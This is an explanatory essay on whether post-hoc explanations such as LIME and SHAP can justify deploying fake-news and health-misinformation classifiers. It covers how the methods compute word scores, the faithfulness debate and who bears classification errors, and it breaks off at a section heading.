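# Whether Post-Hoc Explanations Can Justify Deploying a Classifier in Health Communication and Journalism

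## How a text classifier works and how LIME and SHAP explain it

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". In misinformation detection, the labels are usually "real" and "fake", and the text is often no longer than a headline. The most accurate classifiers tend to be neural networks with many millions of parameters (adjustable numbers), and a person cannot tell from those parameters why the model chose a label. Researchers have therefore developed tools that produce post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's decisions from the outside, most often by scoring how much each word contributed.

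Researchers disagree about whether a classifier with post-hoc explanations is fit for sensitive work, such as screening health claims or helping journalists check stories. Much of the disagreement is about what the scores that explanation tools assign to words mean. That depends on how the classifier produces its output and how LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used tools, use that output to calculate the scores.

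### From a headline to a probability

Most fake-news classifiers start as general language models. *BERT* (2018), which introduced one of the best-known models of this type, describes two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a large body of unlabelled text. In the main exercise, the training program hides 15% of the word pieces in a passage (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), and the model has to predict them from the words on either side. The model learns a good deal this way about how words are used in context.

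The second stage is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the pre-trained model, in this case on thousands of headlines that people have marked as real or fake. They usually change the model's structure only by adding a small output layer, according to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field.

When a new headline comes in, the model splits it into word pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises those lists repeatedly, each time mixing in information from the rest of the headline. What comes out at the top is one list of numbers, **h**, that stands for the headline as a whole. The output layer multiplies each number in **h** by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

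$$p(\text{fake}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

During fine-tuning, the training program compares this probability with the correct label and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. Afterwards, a threshold, usually 0.5, converts the probability into a verdict. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (Patel, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) also gives 0.5 as the typical setting for its detector of false COVID-19 claims and celebrity gossip. The classifier does not look up any sources. A probability of 0.9 means that the headline resembles the headlines labeled "fake" in the training data, in whatever respects the model has learned to track.

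Much larger language models can now label text from a written instruction, without fine-tuning, but fine-tuned classifiers remain competitive. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned classifiers matched or beat prompted language models on every benchmark, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the running cost. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared them with a newer general-purpose decision model that used carefully optimised questions, with the same labelled examples available to both. The fine-tuned classifier did worse on three of 13 test configurations and better on one, with no significant difference on the other nine.

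### Counting the errors

Developers judge a classifier on labelled texts kept out of training. Suppose they hold back 1,000 headlines, of which 100 are fake, and the classifier flags 130 as fake. Of those 130, 80 are fake and 50 are real. The classifier therefore missed 20 fakes and correctly passed 850 real headlines.

Precision is the share of flagged headlines that are fake, here 80 out of 130, or 62%. Recall is the share of fake headlines that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real headlines that it flags by mistake, 50 out of 900, or just under 6%. In symbols, with TP and FP for true and false positives (headlines rightly and wrongly flagged) and TN and FN for true and false negatives (headlines rightly and wrongly passed):

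$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because the same 50 mistakes enter into both. Precision is calculated over all the headlines the classifier flags, and the false positive rate over all the real headlines. This classifier wrongly flags about one real headline in 18, which sounds tolerable, but it may not seem tolerable that more than a third of its flags are wrong.

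All of these figures depend on the threshold. If developers raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, the classifier flags fewer headlines, so recall and the false positive rate each fall or stay the same. Research papers commonly report two summary measures. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.70 in the example). The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake headline gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

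### Two routes to an explanation

None of these measures shows why a particular headline got its score. One way to find out is to use a model simple enough to inspect directly. The standard example is logistic regression on word counts. Each word in the vocabulary has one weight, and the model adds up the weights of the words in the headline, so a person could repeat the sum by hand. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls this interpretability by design. But Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, because a regression with hundreds of weights is too much to take in at once, even though anyone can inspect a single weight.

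The other option is to keep the complicated model and apply a separate procedure after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. It appeals to developers because they don't have to give up any accuracy. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP are also "model-agnostic", meaning that they feed the classifier inputs and record its outputs without using its parameters. The same software can therefore explain a neural network and whatever model later replaces it.

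Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single output, so it is the kind an editor needs to find out why the system flagged a particular story. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a global explanation as one that concerns the behaviour of the model as a whole. A developer who wants to know which words the model relies on in general needs this kind.

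LIME and SHAP both produce attributions, which give each word a score. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have altered the verdict, such as removing the word "miracle" from a headline so that the classifier labels it real. A natural-language explanation justifies the verdict in ordinary sentences, usually written by a language model.

### LIME: deleting words and fitting a line

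*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method relies on the idea that a complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole yet behave quite simply near one input. LIME makes altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on them.

LIME's text version records each distinct word as present (1) or absent (0). *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes in detail how the standard software works. To make one altered copy, the program randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, from one to all of them, and then which ones. It removes every occurrence of each chosen word. By default, the program makes 5,000 copies. It runs each through the classifier and records the probability of "fake", because the predicted label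 alone would give too little information.

Next comes the weighting. Copies that have lost only a word or two are close to the original and should count for more than copies reduced to a stump. If *r* is the share of distinct words that the program has deleted, the weight of the copy is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-r})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls away. At the default of 0.25, a 20-word headline that has lost one word keeps a weight of almost 1. With half its words gone the weight is 0.50, and an empty copy gets exp(−8), or about 0.0003, which is next to nothing.

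Finally the program fits a linear model to the weighted copies. It looks for a constant β₀ and one coefficient per word that make the following sum as small as possible, where *y* is the classifier's output on copy *k* and each *z* is 1 or 0 according to whether that word is still there:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\bigl(y_k - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_{k1} - \dots - \beta_d z_{kd}\bigr)^2$$

The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible because there are so many copies. The coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means the word pushes the output towards "fake", and a negative one means it pushes the output towards "real". Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in the explanation, because a list of 40 scores would explain little.

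Molnar's chapter on *LIME* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the altered copies of the comment that Molnar shows, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is present and drops to 0.17 when it is missing, regardless of the rest of the comment. The explanation therefore gives a large positive score to "channel!" and scores of zero to "visit" and the smiley.

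Real headlines are rarely so tidy, and for them the choice of bandwidth and the effects of deleting words matter more. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and in one of their experiments the coefficient of the word "came" was negative with a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Deleting words also produces strange text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which might become "movie bad". The classifier was trained on natural sentences, so its outputs on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles natural sentences.

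### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a baseline

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP borrows a solution from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies groups of players who must divide what they earn together. It treats the words of a text as the players and divides among them the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and a baseline, the output when no words are known.

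Suppose that the words of a headline arrive one at a time and that the classifier produces a new output after each arrival. The change when "hoax" arrives is its contribution. That change may depend on which words are already there, though, so a single order of arrival would be arbitrary. The Shapley value of a word is its average contribution over all possible orders. Write *v(S)* for the output when only the set of words *S* is known, *s* for the number of words in *S* and *n* for the number of words in the text. Then the score of word *i* is

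$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is just the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* arrive before word *i*.

These scores always add up. If φ₀ is the baseline, then

$$\text{output} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They also require that a feature absent from the input score zero, and that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present. Their central theorem is that the Shapley formula is the only way of assigning additive scores that meets all three requirements. LIME with its usual weights does not meet them all.

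The theorem doesn't define what it means for a word to be unknown. A neural network needs some input, so the software has to put something in the unknown word's place. Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as the model's expected output given the known features, which makes the baseline the average output over the data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish two common ways to compute such an average for tabular data. One draws the missing features only from cases that match the known ones, which preserves correlations between features. The other draws them from the whole dataset. The usual practice for text is cruder. The text tool in the SHAP software library replaces hidden words with a neutral placeholder and uses a single output instead of an average. The baseline is then the classifier's output for a headline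 made up of placeholders, which may be far from its average output on real headlines.

Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. A 20-word headline has 2²⁰ subsets of words, a little over a million, and an exact calculation needs the classifier's output for each one. Programs therefore take shortcuts. The partition method in SHAP arranges the words into a hierarchy of groups and divides credit between groups, then within them. If the hierarchy is balanced, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of words. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but depend on how the words are grouped.

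SHAP scores apply to single cases, whichever method computes them, so the word "hoax" can have different scores in two headlines. Patel and colleagues present LIME as the local half of their system and SHAP as the global half. This division can mislead, because Hatherley and colleagues class SHAP as a local method, and its global charts are summaries of many local results. According to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*, a feature's global importance is the average of its scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, over the cases the user supplies. A word that adds 0.20 to the probability of "fake" in half of the headlines and subtracts 0.20 in the other half would have a global importance of 0.20. The chart would show that the word matters but not in which direction, and a different set of headlines could produce a different chart.

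### The same outputs, two explanations

Suppose a classifier gives the text "vaccine hoax" a 0.90 probability of being fake. The probability is 0.50 with "vaccine" alone, 0.60 with "hoax" alone, and 0.40 with no words.

SHAP can add the two words in only two orders. Adding "vaccine" first raises the output from 0.40 to 0.50, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it second raises the output from 0.60 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.30, so its average is 0.20. "Hoax" contributes 0.20 when added first and 0.40 when added second, for an average of 0.30. The two scores sum to 0.50, the difference between the baseline of 0.40 and the output of 0.90.

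For LIME, take a fit so local that the empty text gets no weight. That leaves three texts, and a linear model with a constant and two coefficients can match all three perfectly. The constant is 0.20, the coefficient of "vaccine" is 0.30 and that of "hoax" is 0.40. (This is an idealised fit. On so short a text the default software would empty about half of its copies, and the numbers would come out somewhat differently.) Adding up each method's scores for the words present, on top of its constant or baseline, shows where the two agree with the classifier and where they don't:

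| Words present | Classifier's output | Sum of SHAP scores and baseline | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "vaccine" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "hoax" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SHAP's scores reproduce the classifier's output exactly for the full text and the empty one but are off by 0.10 for each single word. LIME's scores are exact for the full text and each single word but off by 0.20 for the empty text. No pair of scores could match all four outputs, because the words interact. Alone, "vaccine" adds 0.10 to the baseline and "hoax" adds 0.20, so without interaction the two together would give 0.70. The classifier's actual output is 0.90. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 evenly between the words. The local LIME fit includes all of it in each word's score, because removing either word removes the whole extra amount. If the output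 for both words had been 0.70, both methods would have given "vaccine" a score of 0.10 and "hoax" a score of 0.20.

LIME and SHAP give different scores here because they weight the texts differently. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. These weights are infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the fitted line must pass through both. LIME gives the empty text almost no weight. In this small example, changing LIME's bandwidth so that all four texts count equally makes its coefficients 0.20 and 0.30, the same as the SHAP scores. With longer texts, the two would generally still differ.

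Both columns are correct because the two methods measure different things. LIME's 0.40 for "hoax" is how much the probability would fall if an editor deleted only that word from the text. SHAP's 0.30 is the word's share of the total increase in probability from an empty text to the full text. A fact-checker could easily miss this difference on the screen. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, observe that the two kinds of explanation look largely alike to users, since both show word scores in similar charts. In this example, both would show "hoax" as the stronger signal and "vaccine" as the weaker one.

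## The argument from explanation to deployment

Some researchers treat word scores like these as grounds for deploying a classifier. Patel and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP turn an opaque detector into "a transparent and responsible tool", and that this makes it appropriate for sensitive work in health communications, journalism and policy. Other papers rely on much the same inference without stating it, so Patel and colleagues' explicit version is a good one to examine.

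### What Patel and colleagues measured

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of the BERT family, the compact DistilBERT (about 66 million parameters) and RoBERTa (about 125 million). They first trained only the new output layers, then gradually unfroze the rest, making smaller adjustments to the layers nearest the input so that the models would keep what they had learned in pre-training. They used two datasets. COVID Fake News consists mostly of headlines and short claims about the pandemic, and GossipCop consists of celebrity stories rated by the fact-checking site of that name.

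DistilBERT classified 97.7% of the 2,041 COVID test items correctly (about 47 errors), and RoBERTa classified 85.8% of the 2,500 GossipCop items correctly (about 355 errors). On the two datasets combined, both models had an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.68 for a logistic regression on word frequencies, and DistilBERT took less than half as long per item as RoBERTa. These figures support the paper's efficiency claim that a small model can do about as well as a larger one. But earlier systems had already scored very high on curated COVID data. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) cites a 2021 system that reached an F1 score of 0.9855 in a competition on COVID-19 fake news and placed only fifth of 160 teams.

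The evidence about the explanations is much thinner. Patel and colleagues report that phrases such as "miracle cure" and "shocking" pushed the output towards "fake", while references to statistical sources were associated with "real". LIME and SHAP both gave weight to "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake", and Patel and colleagues take this agreement as support for the reliability of the detector's decisions. But both tools probe the same classifier, so their agreement is at most evidence about how it behaves, and they could agree just as closely on a headline it misclassified.

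The paper also stresses that the explanations do not reduce accuracy. That is true of any post-hoc method because it leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the explanations cannot have removed any errors either.

Patel and colleagues describe the explanations as "faithful" but report no test of whether they match what the model computed. They want fact-checkers and other users to be able to interpret the verdicts, yet no fact-checker or reader took part in the study. Other work has the same gap. *Explainable multilingual and multimodal fake-news detection*, a review, describes progress on explanation as fragmented and finds that some designs using SHAP lack systematic validation with people.

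The study also does not test the system on an unseen source. Patel and colleagues present the GossipCop result as a sign that their system "generalizes well" beyond the pandemic, but their training data included 10,000 GossipCop items. The result shows that the same method works on a second subject, but not how a finished detector would handle a source absent from its training data. Their planned future work includes more languages, tests against deliberate manipulation and a trial on streaming social media data, but no study with users.

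### How the idea developed

The idea goes back to the 2016 paper on LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues, who made the claim more carefully. They argued that explanations help people trust and use machine learning effectively "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible", and proposed inspecting explanations in addition to measuring accuracy. They also ran the kinds of tests missing from the Patel study. To check faithfulness, they used LIME to explain simple classifiers whose important words they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those words.

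The LIME researchers also tested a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94.0% accuracy, and its accuracy fell to 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. LIME's explanations showed that accuracy fell because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In another experiment, the researchers showed 27 graduate students an image classifier that they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten students trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

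In both cases the explanations were valuable because they gave people a reason to reject the classifier. Much of the later work ignored this use. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, notes that many papers assume explanations make people trust a system more, which it calls the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a term taken from earlier work. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of research on AI ethics, found the same assumption in many papers, unclear results where it had been tested, and little discussion of whether the explanations were accurate. The assumption also appears in the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which call transparency and explainability "crucial" for users' trust (quoted in *Designing for Complementarity*, 2024).

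In *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models*, a close forerunner of the Patel study, Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2021) combined DistilBERT with SHAP to detect false claims about COVID-19 and "boost public trust". They did run an experiment, with 244 people in the final analysis. Participants who saw SHAP explanations reported trusting the model's predictions more and being more willing to share the claims than those who saw only the claim and the verdict. Ayoub and colleagues count both increases as successes, even though half of the claims were false.

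Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) make the same inference in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*. They conclude that adding tools such as LIME and SHAP is an effective way to improve the "reliability and trustworthiness" of detectors. They did more testing than Patel and colleagues, measuring how much the output changed when they deleted the highlighted words, but they used only one dataset and did not test with users. They also warn that explanations can mislead and that interpretable models may be more reliable when the stakes are high, which is in tension with their conclusion.

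In *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers*, Sun (2026) writes that the transparency gained from LIME and SHAP "makes the system reliable to be applied in clinics", but the abstract calls for further validation at several institutions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that 128 participants gave higher trust ratings when a language model added written explanations to charts, and presents it as an improvement. Other researchers have moved from highlighted words to full sentences. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), for example, calls for automated methods that give timely, clear justifications with their verdicts.

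However, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found only moderate agreement between word scores and the reasons experts gave. Because such explanations may inform journalistic analysis, the paper argues that researchers should test plausibility (whether an explanation convinces people) separately from faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's computation).

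### Six premises

Patel and colleagues do not set out the steps between their word scores and their conclusion. For the conclusion to follow, something like these six premises would have to be true:

1. The explanation is faithful: it reflects what the model actually computed.
2. It is informative: it narrows down what the model could be doing, beyond what the verdict already shows.
3. It allows a person to judge whether the verdict is right.
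4. It leads people to rely on the system well, accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones.
5. It makes someone answerable for the verdicts.
6. Given good accuracy on test data, nothing more is needed to justify deployment.

This is a reconstruction, but most of it has some basis in the paper. Patel and colleagues call the explanations faithful and write that LIME gives human reviewers a concrete basis for confirming or discrediting a prediction. They expect the explanations to strengthen users' trust, and they say the result meets a demand for "auditable" AI. They imply the last premise by moving directly from transparency to fitness for use.

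Each premise can fail while others hold. Suppose a headline reads "New blood pressure pill linked to fainting, doctors warn". The report is true, but the classifier labels it fake, and the explanation highlights "linked" and "warn". Those words may have driven the output, in which case the explanation is faithful, but an editor could still learn very little from it. A model that always counts alarming words as evidence that a story is fake could produce the same highlights here as a model that does so only in short headlines about drugs, yet the two could classify the next story differently.

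Even if the editor knows exactly how the model handles alarming words, whether the pill causes fainting depends on clinical evidence, which the classifier never used. An expert might recognise that the highlighted words prove nothing and overrule the verdict, while a hurried reader might find the verdict more convincing because of them. The journalist who wrote the report also needs somebody who will hear a complaint and correct the mistake, and a list of words doesn't provide that. Answerability can also exist without explanation, since a publisher can take responsibility for a classifier that nobody understands.

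Premise 6 would remain doubtful even if the explanation did all of this. The detector could still fail on next year's rumours or make most of its mistakes on posts from one community.

### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

How much of this a defender needs to prove depends on how strong their claim is. The strongest claim is that post-hoc explanations are enough to make an accurate classifier fit to deploy. This is the most natural reading of Patel and colleagues' sentence about health communications and journalism. Taken literally, the claim is false. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier had 94% accuracy and came with explanations, but the explanations were the reason not to deploy it. A defender must mean that somebody has examined the explanations and found the model's reasons acceptable. That claim depends heavily on premise 3, because the examiner has to be able to tell good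 reasons from bad ones.

A different claim is that explanation is necessary for deploying a classifier, though it may not be sufficient. Patel and colleagues also come close to this claim when they call explanation "a key requirement for responsible AI in high-stakes applications". *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) similarly says that medical systems need to be explainable to gain the trust of physicians, regulators and patients. But it also reports the objection that an algorithm's tested reliability can itself be a reason to trust its results. *Designing for Complementarity* presents a related objection, that opacity and a lack of causal insight are already routine in medical decisions. If either objection is right, explanation is not necessary for deployment.

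Explanations can also be called "necessary" for adoption rather than for justified deployment. *Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) describes them as necessary for users to adopt AI. People can adopt a system that should not be deployed, so evidence about adoption cannot settle whether deployment is justified.

The most modest claim is that explanation is helpful. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) comes close to this, describing explainable AI as important for transparency in systems that judge news. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) found that evidence of explanations' usefulness in practice was still lacking, and suggested that trustworthy systems might also need regulation and external validation, meaning tests on data from elsewhere. In a 2020 talk described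 in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argued that explanations can make doctors overconfident and should instead be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws.

The claim that explanations are helpful doesn't require all the premises. If a developer learns from LIME that a detector relies on the name of a website, and then fixes the problem, the explanation has been useful even if no reader could have made sense of it. Testing this claim also takes different evidence. Researchers have to compare how well people do a particular task with and without explanations, whereas a single counterexample can refute the claim that explanations are sufficient (a well-explained classifier that is unfit for use) or necessary (a justified deployment without explanations).

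### Three uses and who bears the errors

"Journalism" and "health communication" name whole fields, and a classifier could do very different jobs in either. The case for deployment depends on what happens when the classifier gives a post a high score. Three uses cover much of the range:

- Ranking: the score decides a claim's place in a fact-checker's queue, and the fact-checker decides whether it is true.
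- Warning labels: software attaches a visible warning to every post that scores above a threshold, and readers decide what to make of it.
- Automatic demotion: software shows every such post to fewer people, with no human review beforehand.

The last two give the classifier more authority than Facebook's system had, as *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) describes it. Facebook's algorithms selected claims and matched them to earlier fact-checks, but the company added warnings or reduced distribution based on verdicts from independent fact-checkers.

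Neumann and colleagues separate the people whom an error can affect into those who post a claim, those who look for information and those whom the claim is about. Take the true report about the blood pressure pill, which the classifier marks as fake, and a false post that a herbal tea can replace insulin, which it passes as real. The costs fall on different people in each use:

| Use | False positive: the true report about the pill | False negative: the false post about insulin |
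|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The fact-checker, who spends time on a true report while other claims wait | Patients who believe the post, which may sit too low in the queue for anyone to check |
| Warning label | The author, who loses credibility, and patients who dismiss a real danger | Patients who see the post without a warning |
| Automatic demotion | The author, who loses an audience, and patients who never see the report | Patients who see the post, which circulates at full reach |

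False positives do the least harm in ranking, because a person can still find that the report is true. Neumann and colleagues agree that sending a claim for checking does not in itself harm anyone if the checking is perfect, but they consider perfect checking unrealistic and warn that errors at one stage can compound errors at the next. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reaches a compatible conclusion about AI detection in general, that it is useful for triage and monitoring but unsuited to judging accuracy on its own.

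Fact-checkers usually choose claims that matter to the public, whereas a fake-news score measures resemblance to earlier fakes. Ranking claims by that score could put a dangerous rumour in a new style at the bottom of the queue. Choosing by public interest can also miss rumours. Neumann and colleagues point out that a rumour aimed at one immigrant community may never count as interesting to the general public.

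A warning label makes the classifier's mistake public. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which labels made content less credible. This is the intended effect on the insulin post, but it does harm when the report about the pill is labelled by mistake. The author's reputation may also suffer, particularly if the classifier repeats the mistake. Falsehoods that the classifier misses can also hurt people who never read them. Neumann and colleagues mention WhatsApp rumours that led a mob to murder the people described in them.

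Automatic demotion raises a more basic problem for the argument. Premises 3 and 4 concern a person who reads the explanation and then decides whether to accept the verdict, but in this case the software acts before anyone reads the explanation. The explanation can matter only later, to an auditor, a developer or an author who appeals.

These people need different explanations. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish the developers of a system, the operators who use its outputs, the validators who audit it and the subjects whom its decisions affect. They list methods such as LIME and SHAP as the best fit for developers and validators. They recommend counterfactual explanations for operators and subjects, who here would include the fact-checker and the author of the report about the pill.

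## Whether explanations are faithful to the model

The argument for deployment depends on the premise that an explanation reflects what the classifier computed. A fact-checker cannot verify this by reading the highlighted words, because words can look like sensible reasons for a "fake" verdict without having influenced it. Researchers have therefore tried to define faithfulness precisely enough to test, and their tests have given mixed results for LIME and SHAP.

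### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. LIME's explanation that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" was apparently faithful but not plausible, since nobody would accept "Posting" as a reason to call a message Christian or atheist. Conversely, a text generator trained on human-written justifications may produce convincing reasons for a classifier's output without any information about how the classifier reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might take it for the real basis of a prediction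 that a defendant will reoffend.

They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use it will tend to accept the verdicts with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their decisions will improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Better decisions may be a good reason to use a system, but they are not evidence that its explanations are faithful.

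Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't help establish whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against comparing the highlighted words with those human annotators consider important. When a verdict is wrong, a faithful explanation should reveal the model's bad reasons, but this comparison would penalise it for doing so. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as the power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful.

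The phrase "reasoning process" allows more than one standard of faithfulness. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP are model-agnostic, so they can at best be faithful to the classifier's behaviour, which means correctly describing how its output changes when the words change. They cannot show the intermediate steps. Faithfulness to behaviour is enough for an editor who wants to know whether the classification depends on the word "miracle", but not for a researcher who wants to know how the network represents medical claims.

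### Whether a simplified explanation must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore depart from the model somewhere. Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, people who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust the explanation or, in turn, the model. Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start.

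The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, and Jacovi and Goldberg reach much the same conclusion, that an explanation loses information and so must diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In the "vaccine hoax" example, LIME's score for "hoax" was correct for that text but didn't cover how the classifier treats the word in other headlines. The score therefore doesn't justify a fact-checker in concluding that the classifier always treats "hoax" as a strong sign of fakery.

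Incomplete explanations thus mislead when people apply them too widely, and the software seldom shows how widely they apply. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that methods like LIME sometimes don't specify the region in which their simple model is accurate. Rudin's point about the 90% is strongest here because users usually don't know where the errors are. If they did, an error rate of one in ten might be tolerable.

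Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same premise, that any method will fail on some input, but they conclude that publishing more counterexamples is unproductive. They call instead for measures of how faithful a method is. Researchers might find that LIME is faithful enough for movie reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of headline but not others. On this view, Patel and colleagues' claim of faithfulness may be true, but it means little without a measurement.

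Rudin also objects that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Since race correlates with both in the data, a simple model based on race could imitate the predictions fairly well, and someone could wrongly conclude from it that the original model predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

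This objection applies only partly to LIME. ProPublica worked from existing records, in which race and criminal history were correlated. LIME deletes words from the input and measures how the classifier's output changes, so a word that the classifier ignores should get a score close to zero. However, LIME could not distinguish between two classifiers that respond identically to every deletion but compute their outputs differently.

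### Useful simplifications and "ersatz understanding"

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but deny that this makes them useless. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who observed in 2019 that models and idealisations contribute to scientific understanding even though they are literally false. Physics students, for instance, learn a great deal from frictionless planes, which don't exist. An explanation might likewise omit most of what a classifier does and still help people understand it.

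The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists know what a frictionless plane leaves out and can estimate the resulting error or put the friction back. A fact-checker shown five highlighted words usually doesn't know what is missing or how much it matters. The reply is stronger when someone has measured what people learn from the simplification. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. This is more relevant to faithfulness than evidence that people made better decisions would be, because participants were predicting the model's output rather than the correct answer.

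Hatherley and colleagues also cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019) to support the point that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on experts anyway. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and list the symptoms afterwards. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect faithfulness only from software. But patients rely on doctors largely because of their training and track record, and because patients can ask them further questions. If experts' stated reasons are not what justifies relying on them, the comparison suggests that the same is true of a classifier's explanations.

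Critics think unfaithful explanations can do harm. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works. They say the explanations come from a second algorithm fitted to the black box's outputs, and the reasons it gives are not necessarily the real reasons for a prediction or causally related to them. They also worry about robustness, because changing a few pixels of a medical image may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to account for the difference.

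The claim about causes is too broad for LIME and SHAP, since both measure how the classifier's output changes when the text is altered. LIME would be very unlikely to have passed Ribeiro and colleagues' test on simple classifiers if its scores were unrelated to the models.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who can use several approximations of a model to generate hypotheses and then test them. This exception narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A developer who sees "Posting" in an explanation can remove that word from the messages and measure the effect, but someone reading a highlighted word beside a warning label on social media cannot test anything. The charge of ersatz understanding is therefore much more serious for that reader.

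### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

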